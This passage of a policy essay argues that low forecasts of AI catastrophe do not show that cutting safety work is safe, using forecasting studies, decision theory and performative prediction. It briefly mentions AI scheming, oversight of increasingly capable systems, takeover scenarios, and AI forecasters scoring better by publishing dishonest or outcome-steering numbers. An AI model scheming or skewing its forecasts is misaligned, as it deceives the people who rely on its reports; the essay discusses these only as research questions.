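He explained elsewhere what he meant by agency. In a thread that Futurism quotes, he wrote that AI isn't "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", because it advances through the work of particular people, who can choose what to build. Fortune (2023) reports that at a press event in Paris that June, he accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. He said the machines would run in a data centre with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build ...".

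LeCun's estimate therefore depends on a lot of mitigation. Somebody has to notice through testing that a design is unsafe, and then whoever is in charge has to stop pursuing it. If a company cited his low estimate while dissolving the team that tests its models, it would be removing the people he expects to notice unsafe designs.

It is much less clear that his estimate relies on regulation. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* quotes his post with an added note in brackets that he was estimating the risk "without strong regulation". If that reading is correct, his forecast assumed no strong regulation, and a legislator could cite it against a strict new law without contradicting it, though the forecast might still be wrong.

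LeCun's other remarks on regulation are mostly hostile. He accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit their own companies. He feared that a few firms would end up controlling AI. In January 2024 he compared calls to regulate superhuman AI to calling in 1925 for the regulation of transatlantic flights at near the speed of sound.

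But he seems to accept that powerful AI may eventually need rules. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a conference session, reports that he expects human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, with guardrails as part of its design. It also reports that he compares its safety to that of aircraft, which comes from careful engineering and regulation. This fits the 1925 comparison if he objects to writing the rules before anyone knows what the machine will look like. He would then be relying on some future regulation as well as on engineers, and a politician who cited him in favour of a permanent ban on AI rules would leave out part of his reasoning. The summary may not follow his exact words, though, so it is weak evidence on its own.

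Business Insider reports that Bengio fully accepted LeCun's view that human-level AI could take anywhere from a few years to a few decades, but thought there was too much uncertainty and the stakes were too high. They seem to disagree over how reliably people will use their agency. "You just don't build it" works only if developers recognise the danger in time and all of them stop. Axios describes leading AI companies as under pressure from shareholders and investors to build quickly, while rivals in the US and China develop their own powerful models. LeCun's optimism depends on those companies holding back despite that pressure, or finding that safe designs also sell best.

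People leave out much of this when they repeat his estimate. The 2023 post, as quoted, contains no number, but TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts his estimate below 0.01%. PauseAI gives the asteroid comparison, and in September 2026 Axios quoted him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios adds that he considers any guess a wild one, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as exact as 0.01%.

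The comparisons also imply very different upper limits. LeCun didn't use the tournament's forecasts, but they provide rough numbers. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.0043% from all natural causes together, including asteroids, and at 0.074% from nuclear weapons. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 4%. Depending on the comparison and on what counts as a nuclear holocaust, "less likely than" could therefore mean below 0.0043% or below 4%, which is more than 900 times as high.

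### Low forecasts from people who want more safety work

Many of the people behind the low figures would object to seeing them used for a cut. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide three kinds of resources among different catastrophic risks:

- an additional $10,000;
- the time of 100 new researchers;
- $50 billion, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid catastrophes.

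Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

The exception is informative because the $50 billion question assumes no existing spending. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that AI was underfunded at the time, so the next dollar was better spent there. This would fit their forecasts, which rated catastrophe almost twice as likely from nuclear weapons as from AI. But they also rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, so some of them may have favored AI for the next dollar simply because they cared most about extinction.

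These answers are limited evidence about budgets, because participants had to divide the money among catastrophic risks and couldn't choose schools or hospitals instead. The questions also didn't ask whether to cut existing AI safety work. But the answers show that a forecaster can put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1% and still rank AI first for additional money. Hadshar points out that the size of a risk doesn't by itself determine how much to spend on it, because even a high forecast is no reason to spend if nothing can reduce the risk, and a low forecast may be no reason to stop if current spending is very small.

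One sceptic in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another called the overall risk low at a glance but "far too high considering the stakes". A third sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were unacceptable. The median sceptic forecast a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale.

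One participant in the sceptical group objected to the study's labels and considered themselves concerned about risk. Rosenberg and colleagues say that many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, but don't say how many. The quoted participants don't endorse any particular law or budget. Still, a politician who cited these sceptics in support of cutting safety work would be misrepresenting at least some of them.

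### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer politicians not to quote either side's numbers. Their reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concern the legitimacy of government as well as the quality of the forecasts. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain to the public where it came from. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden people and companies now for a speculative future benefit.

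A forecaster's good record can't replace that explanation, in their view, because ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggeration of rare events. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that they never go below 1%. The first is better, but the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. If ε is the second forecaster's minimum, here 0.01, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as follows:

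logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts

Brier score: 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts

These are two standard ways of scoring predictions, and no human forecaster will ever make that many. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who forecast AI risk tend to give high numbers, because belief in AI's power draws people into AI research and worry about existential risk may draw people into forecasting. They think even the superforecasters' estimates could be far too high.

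Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might instead underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive and leave them aside. They justify this by saying that the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates, and so have to defend them. They would want the same scrutiny for underestimation if people ever advocated restrictive policies on the basis of low estimates.

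People are more likely to cite a low estimate to repeal a safety rule than to restrict AI, since hardly anyone would restrict AI because the risk is low. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom, the rule's defenders would still have to justify it, because repeal restricts nobody. But their argument about reliability applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Someone seeking repeal could therefore fairly say that nobody has shown the rule to be necessary, but couldn't cite the 0.38% estimate as proof that it isn't.

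Publicly funded safety research costs taxpayers money, but it doesn't stop anyone from building or releasing a model, so the special burden of justification on those who restrict freedom does little to support cutting it. Some of this research would probably also count among the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour for being helpful even if the risk is negligible.

A commenter on the essay fairly objects that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They say they will argue this in a later essay. The commenter also thought that good policies should help on balance whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. A government that applied this test would have fewer policies to choose from, and couldn't reject a restriction merely because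 the forecasts behind it were weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor also quote the tournament's medians without mentioning that some forecasters expected regulation. This omission doesn't weaken their argument, because they tell policymakers to ignore the numbers. But a reader who took the 0.38% from their essay as a reason to follow its advice against restrictions would be relying on a figure that is low partly because some superforecasters expected governments to regulate.

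## Why a low estimate does not show that a cut is safe

The argument from a low estimate to a cut has a step that is easy to leave out. Suppose an official wants to close a government's AI safety programme, and a respected forecaster has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.5% (an invented number, like those in the two cases below). Written out in full, the official's argument is:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 1.5%.
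2. If the government closes the programme, the chance will still be about 1.5%.
3. A 1.5% chance is low enough to live with.
4. So the government can safely close the programme.

The argument wrongly claims that the chance will stay at about 1.5% after the programme closes. The forecaster never said so, and may believe it won't. Many people, including the sceptic in the 2023 study who called 1% a high risk, would also deny that 1.5% is low enough to live with, but the argument fails even if everyone agrees that it is.

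The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a similar mistake. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He is wrong because studying raises his chance of passing. The official is more like a student who stops studying because his teacher gives him a 98.5% chance of passing, when the teacher gave that estimate because he always studies.

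According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the student may treat passing and failing as fixed possibilities only if he is sure that studying has no effect on his chance of passing. But an official who is equally sure that the safety programme has no effect on the risk doesn't need the forecast, because a useless programme is worth closing whether the risk is 1.5% or 40%.

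### One forecast, two very different cuts

The asteroid calculation works for AI too, with any number of policy paths:

P(catastrophe) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(catastrophe | path)

Take just two paths, one on which people hold safety effort at its present level and one on which they cut it. Two forecasters both see a 90% chance that people hold it:

Case A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

Case B: 0.9 × 1.4% + 0.1 × 2.4% = 1.5%

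Both forecasters publish 1.5%. In Case A, a cut raises the risk by 5 percentage points, from 1% to 6%. In Case B, it raises the risk by 1 point, from 1.4% to 2.4%. An official who has only the published figure can't tell which forecaster they are quoting, or whether the real effect of a cut is larger or smaller than in either case.

In a footnote to *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest more generally that the chance of doom given a safety strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than the unconditional chance, which includes guesses about people's choices. Gaps like the one in Case A are also plausible. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI misalignment at 9% if organisations and governments make pragmatic efforts to address AI risks, 8 points lower than under business as usual.

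The published figure does set one limit. No term in the sum can be negative, so the term for the cut can't be larger than the total:

P(catastrophe | cut) ≤ P(catastrophe) ÷ P(cut)

With a forecast of 1.5% and a 10% chance of a cut, the risk after a cut is at most 15%. With a 1% chance of a cut, the formula gives 150%, which sets no limit. So the more confident a forecaster is that safety work will continue, the less a low forecast shows about the risk if that work stops. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters' 0.38% and thought a deep cut had a 1% chance could consistently put the risk after that cut as high as 38%.

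A low estimate does not show that a cut is safe even if, as a supporter of the cut may argue, the forecaster has already allowed for the possibility of one. In Case A, the forecaster gave a cut a 10% chance, and that possibility contributes 0.6 of the forecast's 1.5 percentage points. Once the government decides to make the cut, its chance becomes 100%, and the forecast must rise from 1.5% to 6%. The original forecast included only a tenth of the extra risk from the cut.

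The same allowance makes a cut look slightly less harmful than it is. The 6% is 4.5 points above the published 1.5%, but the difference between cutting the programme and keeping it is 5 points. The published forecast already includes half a point for the possibility of a cut. A law that guaranteed the programme would lower the forecast to 1% without anyone having learned anything about AI.

### Weighing the extra risk against the savings

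A cut that adds some risk can still be worth making if it saves enough money. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives a way to compare the added risk with the savings. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

If the catastrophe kills everyone, the cut in Case A costs the equivalent of $500,000 per person and the cut in Case B costs $100,000. No safety programme is that expensive, so on these values both cuts would lose far more than they saved. One research programme probably has a much smaller effect, though. If both effects were a thousand times smaller, the costs would be $500 and $100 per person. A cut that saved $200 per person over the same period would then be a mistake in Case A but a good idea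 in Case B, even though the forecast could be 1.5% in both.

Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, a little below the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI. The comparison is loose, because spending on AI safety might reduce the risk by more or less than the Covid response did. Jones allows for this when he finds that 5% of GDP a year could be justified against a 1% risk over two decades, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". In most of the scenarios he models, he finds a case for spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations.

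Shulman and Thornley agree that the case for prevention doesn't depend on concern for the far future. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. They reject the longtermist argument as a basis for policy in a democracy because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

A cut can have benefits besides saving money. For example, repealing a rule that slows the release of AI systems would bring forward whatever good those systems do. Estimating the extra risk to weigh against these benefits still requires comparing the risk with the cut to the risk without it.

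### A small hazard or good protection

The official can reasonably reply that a forecast may be low because AI isn't very dangerous, rather than because people are guarding against the danger well. A town may have few house fires because its houses are made of stone or because its fire brigade is excellent. Only the town with stone houses could close its fire station with little added risk.

Safety engineers distinguish between the two explanations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that an AI system is safe enough to use, describes how engineers usually try to eliminate a hazard first, then reduce the risk from any hazard they can't eliminate, and then ask whether people will tolerate the residual risk. A nuclear plant always has some risk of a radiological spill, however small, because of what the plant is for.

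The paper's AI example is deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested it against scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a developer skipped this training on the same model because the risk was under 1%, the risk would rise back to over 10%.

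Some developers also assess the hazard separately from their safeguards when they plan precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework for identifying the level of ability at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". Before release, the company considers how much its safeguards have reduced the risk and whether the data suggest that many people will try to misuse the model. The final risk could be low because the safeguards stop many attempts or because hardly anyone tries, and the company could relax the safeguards only in the second case.

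Ord's two reasons for lower climate risk divide in the same way. He calls the reduction in emissions a causal change in the risk, and the better estimate of how the climate reacts to carbon an evidential one. Many of the most dire climate predictions assumed the worst of four standard paths for carbon emissions, but the world is now heading between the two lowest. For forty years, scientists' likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon in the atmosphere was 1.5–4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. It is now 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. A politician who cites a lower climate forecast as a reason to repeal climate policies needs to know how much of the fall came from each change, because repeal could undo only the causal one.

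Ord's talk has some good news about AI that doesn't depend on a safety budget. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have plenty of information about human values, and the remaining challenge is to make them care. They also aren't agents by nature, so the main threat scenario in his book, about AI systems that act in the world to achieve their goals, doesn't directly apply to them. But Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, and developers have since done so, which makes this second reassurance out of date even though it never depended on safety funding.

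Research also matters when an estimate changes because of new evidence. Scientists narrowed the climate range by improving their understanding of feedbacks such as cloud formation. Ending AI safety research would leave existing findings intact, but researchers would take longer to discover whether AI is safer or more dangerous than people feared.

The official may be right that the hazard is small, but the 1.5% estimate doesn't show this, because a forecaster who expected good protection against a larger hazard could give the same number. The official needs to know the forecaster's reasons to tell the two cases apart.

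### Which reasons for optimism need continued effort

Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to sort those reasons. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They count near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy within the next few thousand years as destruction. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and they describe four "survival stories" in which that happens.

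| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | the science is too hard, so nobody can build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | very little |
| Cultural plateau | humanity bans research into AI that powerful | agree on a ban, enforce it and keep it in place |
| Alignment | powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | develop alignment methods, and perhaps treat AI systems well |
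| Oversight | people reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity | monitor and control ever more capable systems |

A technical plateau would protect humanity even if every safety team closed. Cappelen and colleagues define it broadly enough to include AI too weak to destroy humanity, either on its own or in the hands of terrorists, so the superforecasters' point that killing everyone is extraordinarily hard fits here. A cut could still do harm during a plateau, because AI systems could malfunction or spread misinformation without threatening everyone. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that the plateau will happen. Millions of AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous enough to destroy humanity if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons.

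A forecaster who is optimistic because of oversight is counting on more safety work in future. People would have to keep catching dangerous systems for thousands of years as those systems became more capable, and small yearly risks add up. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 3,000 years is about 26%. Every safeguard also has a weak point, such as an inattentive supervisor or an off switch that fails.

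It is less clear whether alignment depends on safety work. It could come partly by luck, for example if powerful AI systems turned out to care only about mathematics and left people alone. Rohin Shah's 30% chance that the first thing developers try just works relies on something like this luck. But most defenders of alignment probably expect it to take some work. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that alignment is likely to fail. An AI might want some power without wanting so much that it destroys humanity, just as a father wants money for his children without always wanting more. But when Svarc describes what a pessimist has to prove, he assumes "non-trivial efforts" to prevent the disaster through earlier alignment work, so his optimism isn't a reason to stop paying for that work.

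A cultural plateau needs a lot of effort, but much of it is political. Governments would have to accept that AI is extremely dangerous, forgo the profits and keep their rivals from racing ahead. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade them. This leads to an awkward argument for cutting some kinds of safety work. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

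This argument is serious, but it doesn't help the official. It supports a cut only if AI is so dangerous that the world needs a shock, and a low estimate implies nearly the opposite. Cappelen and colleagues also want people to prepare to use any accident to win a ban, which would itself take money and staff. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

Cappelen and colleagues also use the four stories to forecast the risk. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the forecast multiplies their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. The risk falls to 0.01% if each chance of success is 90%, and rises to about 66% if each is 10%.

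Two invented optimists show why the reasons matter more than the total. Tess puts her faith in a technical plateau and Omar in oversight:

| | Tess | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a technical plateau succeeds | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that a cultural plateau succeeds | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that alignment succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that oversight succeeds | 50% | 90% |
| Risk if safety effort continues | 2.25% | 2.25% |
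| Risk if a cut halves the chance that oversight succeeds | about 3.4% | about 12.4% |

The same cut adds about 1 percentage point to Tess's forecast and 10 to Omar's. An official could quote Tess in support of the cut with some justification, though she still expects it to raise the risk by half. Quoting Omar would clearly be self-undermining use.

Most real optimists are probably a mixture of the two. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80% must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of succeeding to keep the risk below 5%. To reach the official's 1.5%, that person would have to raise the 75% to 92.5%. So even a forecaster who is fairly sure that nobody will ever build extremely powerful AI may be relying heavily on expected safety work to reach a low forecast.

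The list of stories may be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that humanity might survive among many superhuman AI systems that restrain one another, even if people control none of them. He concludes that the method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because a forecaster can always overlook a way to survive. In a reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story and agree about the upper limit, but they doubt that their method overstates the risk by much.

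Dung's story seems to need no safety work, because rivalry between the AI systems protects people. The version in the reply relies more on some of the systems being aligned, and on research into using trusted AI to test more capable AI. If a forecaster is counting on rival AI systems, no one can tell whether a cut matters until the forecaster says which version they mean.

### When a cut does follow from a low forecast

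A low forecast can support a cut if it already assumes the cut, because a cut can't add more risk than the total that remains after it. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million even with the programme closed, closing it adds at most 1 in a million. Avoiding that risk is worth about $10 per person on Jones's values, so the official has a sound argument for the cut if the programme costs more than that per person. But the forecast must estimate the risk that would result from closing the programme, not what news of a closure would suggest about the state of the world.

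An unconditional forecast is almost as useful as one that assumes the cut if the forecaster thought the cut was likely. If the forecast is 1 in a million and the forecaster gave the cut a 50% chance, the risk after the cut is at most 2 in a million. The published AI forecasts are thousands of times higher than this and rarely include the forecaster's estimate of how likely a cut is, so they can't support the argument for a cut in this way.

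The official can also show that this programme does very little, perhaps because it is badly run or because somebody else does the same work. That argument does not need a low forecast. If the risk is 40% with or without the programme, closing it is safe in the only sense that matters to the decision, and the government should probably spend the money on something that works better.

Claims that one set of safeguards makes little difference should be treated with some care, because many people can make them at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company framework's argument that if other models are equally capable and have few mitigations, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That may well be true for each company, but if every company drops its safeguards for this reason, none will remain.

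A series of small cuts can go wrong in the same way. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which spent decades reducing their cash reserves as governments deregulated them. This seemed harmless for a long time because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the system could no longer absorb a shock. She worries that decisions about AI are similar, with each adding too little risk to justify caution even though together they add a lot. An official who plans to cut a safety budget every year therefore needs an estimate of the risk after the last cut as well as after the first.

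## When publishing a forecast changes the policy it assumes

If an official cuts the safety budget because of a low forecast, the cut changes the risk that the forecaster was estimating. A forecaster who expects this has to decide whether to include the effect of the cut in the published estimate, and that effect can be large.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that was sound until a rumour spread that it wasn't. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank failed, which made the rumour true. In a footnote, Merton, a sociologist, called the opposite case, a self-defeating forecast, a "suicidal prophecy". He thought predictions change outcomes only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, doesn't alter its orbit.

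Most people who publish high forecasts of AI catastrophe presumably hope that doing so will help prevent it. But high forecasts can also make catastrophe more likely. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, warns that a gloomy forecast that people trust could lead to panic, short-sighted grabs for resources, or a feeling that effort is pointless.

### Can a public forecast come true?

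In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts were bound to fail, because publishing an authoritative one would change what people bought and sold and so make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster could in principle allow for this reaction. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts in the same year.

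Suppose the forecaster knows, for every number they might publish, what the risk will be once people have reacted to it. Write p for the published number and R(p) for the risk that follows. The forecaster needs a number for which

p = R(p)

A forecast is self-consistent if it still comes true after people have read it and acted on it. Mathematicians call the number in such a forecast a fixed point.

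Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use a square to explain why some forecast will remain accurate after people react to it. The published forecast runs along the bottom of the square, from 0% to 100%, and the risk that follows runs up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line from the left edge to the right edge shows the risk that follows each forecast once people react. This line can't start below the diagonal or finish above it, so if it is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The forecaster publishes the number at that point.

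The 1954 result applies only if people's reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published number never causes a sudden jump in what they do. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection that real reactions are rarely continuous. The objection has some force for safety policy, because a legislature either passes a bill or doesn't. But the separate decisions of many funders and developers could add up to a fairly smooth reaction.

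Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know people's whole reaction, including how far they will believe the forecast. If readers are sceptical, the self-consistent number is different. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

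### An invented model of risk and effort

A small model shows how much depends on the reaction. Let m stand for safety effort, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything useful that anyone could do), and suppose that

risk = 10% − 9 percentage points × m

The risk is therefore 10% with no mitigation and 1% at full effort. The forecaster knows this formula exactly. The only difficulty is that governments choose m after reading the forecast.

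Suppose first that governments fund safety work fully if the published risk is 3% or more, and otherwise not at all. Full funding lowers the risk to 1%, while no funding leaves it at 10%. Any forecast of 3% or more is then too high, and any forecast below 3% is too low, so no published forecast can be accurate.

Now suppose that governments react gradually, and set m equal to the published risk divided by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. A self-consistent forecast then exists:

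p = 10% − 9 × (p ÷ 5)

p = 10% ÷ 2.8 ≈ 3.57%

If the forecaster publishes 3.57%, governments make 71% of the full effort and the risk is 3.57%. But a small mistake grows. Suppose the forecaster publishes 3.5% instead. Effort falls slightly, and the risk comes out at 3.7%. The next forecaster looks at the effort governments are now making, works out correctly that the risk is 3.7%, and publishes that. Governments respond with more effort, and the risk falls to about 3.3%. If forecasters carry on like this, they publish:

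3.5% → 3.7% → 3.3% → 4.0% → 2.8% → 4.9% → 1.1% → 7.9% → 1% → 8.2% → 1% → 8.2%

From then on the forecasts alternate between 1% and 8.2%. Every forecaster after the first correctly estimates the risk at the level of effort they can see, but is wrong about what happens next. When the forecast is 1%, governments conclude there is little to worry about and cut their effort by four fifths.

If governments react half as strongly, so that m is the published risk divided by 10%, the self-consistent forecast is 5.26% and repeated forecasts do settle there, but slowly. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 5.26% from the one before and nine tenths as far away, so a forecaster who starts at 1% then publishes 9.1%, 1.8% and 8.4%. The error takes 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size, or more than two decades if forecasts come out once a year.

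| How governments react | Self-consistent forecast | What happens if forecasters keep updating |
|---|---|---|
| full effort at a published risk of 3% or more, otherwise none | none exists | forecasts alternate between 1% and 10% |
| effort = published risk ÷ 5%, up to full effort | 3.57% | forecasts move away from it and alternate between 1% and 8.2% |
| effort = published risk ÷ 10%, up to full effort | 5.26% | forecasts slowly settle on it |

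The swings between successive forecasts grow if each extra percentage point of published risk leads governments to lower the real risk by more than a point, and die down if the reduction is smaller.

Real governments would probably notice the pattern after a swing or two, and they also watch each other. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations when they turn out to be wrong, and most people are one of two kinds. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling.

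A funder might pay for safety research because everybody else is neglecting it, while a developer might drop precautions because rivals are dropping theirs. Both responses seem to occur in AI. If everyone reacted like the developer, a forecast that safety effort will collapse could help cause the collapse.

Even when no single published number would come true, a forecaster can be right on average by choosing between numbers at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that this is always possible, even if people's reaction jumps at a threshold. In the 3% example, the forecaster would publish 3% with probability 7/9 and a number just under 3% with probability 2/9. The average risk is then 7/9 × 1% + 2/9 × 10% = 3%, which matches the average forecast.

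Nobody should want this forecast, though, because the real risk is always either 1% or 10%, and a reader who sees "about 3%" can't tell which. Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own result, using the example of an event whose probability is always one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who randomly announces either 50% or just above it is right on average, but these are the least informative forecasts available, and 0% or 100% would have been off by only one point.

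### A stable forecast and a good outcome

Perdomo's theorem belongs to a field that he founded with three colleagues, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The field is about predictions that influence what they predict, usually ones made by machine learning systems. For example, if a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and its traffic gets heavier. Engineers commonly respond by retraining the system on the new data, but people then react to the new predictions, and the cycle repeats.

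Researchers distinguish two goals for a forecaster. A prediction is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would have been better, judged by what happens after the original one is published. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each possible prediction is judged by the reaction it would cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the forecaster never sees evidence against them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which repeated retraining leads to a stable prediction that has the largest error of any possible prediction once people's reactions are counted.

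A stable, correct forecast can leave people worse off than one that turns out to be wrong. In the model with a divisor of 10%, the self-consistent forecast leaves a 5.26% chance of catastrophe. If the forecaster publishes 10% instead, governments make the full effort and the chance falls to 1%. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes this as a tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards good ones. A government therefore has no reason to be content with a forecast just because it will come true.

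### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

Tournament organisers usually try to keep forecasters honest with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under a proper rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. The proof of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. It counts a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is published. If a forecast isn't self-consistent, the real probability could be much higher or lower than the published one, and nobody could base a decision on the forecast. The paper proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the forecaster scores better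 by reporting a number other than the honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring number is almost never the honest one.

The invented model gives an extreme example. If p is the published forecast and r the risk that follows, the average Brier penalty is

(p − r)² + r × (1 − r)

and lower is better. The first part measures the error in the forecast. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and shrinks as r approaches 0% or 100%. With a divisor of 10%, publishing the honest 5.26% gives a penalty of about 0.050. Publishing 10%, after which the risk falls to 1%, gives 0.0081 + 0.0099 = 0.018, which is the lowest penalty possible here. So a forecaster who cares only about their score will publish a number ten times too high.

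In this case the dishonest forecast happens to make the world safer, but the score doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts bank runs. Readers' reactions produce three self-consistent forecasts, of 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same average Brier penalty, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second.

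For events that either happen or don't, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided the reaction to the forecast has no jumps. But these rules can require very uneven payments, such as millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and designed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model, which allows for audits.

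Oesterheld and colleagues suggest adjusting the forecast while treating the outcome as fixed, so that the forecaster gains nothing from influencing it. Repeating this adjustment leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. They wrote mainly about AI forecasters, whose incentive to influence outcomes matters more in practice now that projects such as the Automatic AI Risks Outlook have AI systems estimate catastrophic risks. The problem is less pressing for human forecasts of extinction, because nobody would survive to score them.

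### What the forecaster should publish

Suppose governments are making the full effort, the risk is 1%, and they will react to any published forecast as in the model with a divisor of 10%. The forecaster has at least four options.

| What the forecaster publishes | Effort afterwards | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the risk at today's effort: 1% | 10% of full | 9.1% |
| the self-consistent forecast: 5.26% | 53% of full | 5.26% |
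| a number shaded upward: 10% | full | 1% |
| the whole schedule: 10% with no effort, 1% with full effort, and the values in between | whatever governments choose | the value on the schedule for that effort |

Forecasters can reasonably ignore the reaction to a forecast when people have no time to react. Some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only a short way ahead, before new public health measures could make much difference. A forecaster who looks ahead to 2100 can't avoid it this way. The 1% in the first row is correct when the forecaster calculates it, but publishing it leads to a risk nine times as high.

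The self-consistent forecast is accurate if the forecaster correctly predicts the reaction to it. It suits readers who can't affect policy and want to know what is coming. It is odd advice for a government, because an official who asks how large the risk is in order to decide what to do gets an answer that already includes a guess at that decision. The official can't tell from the 5.26% figure that a risk of 1% was achievable.
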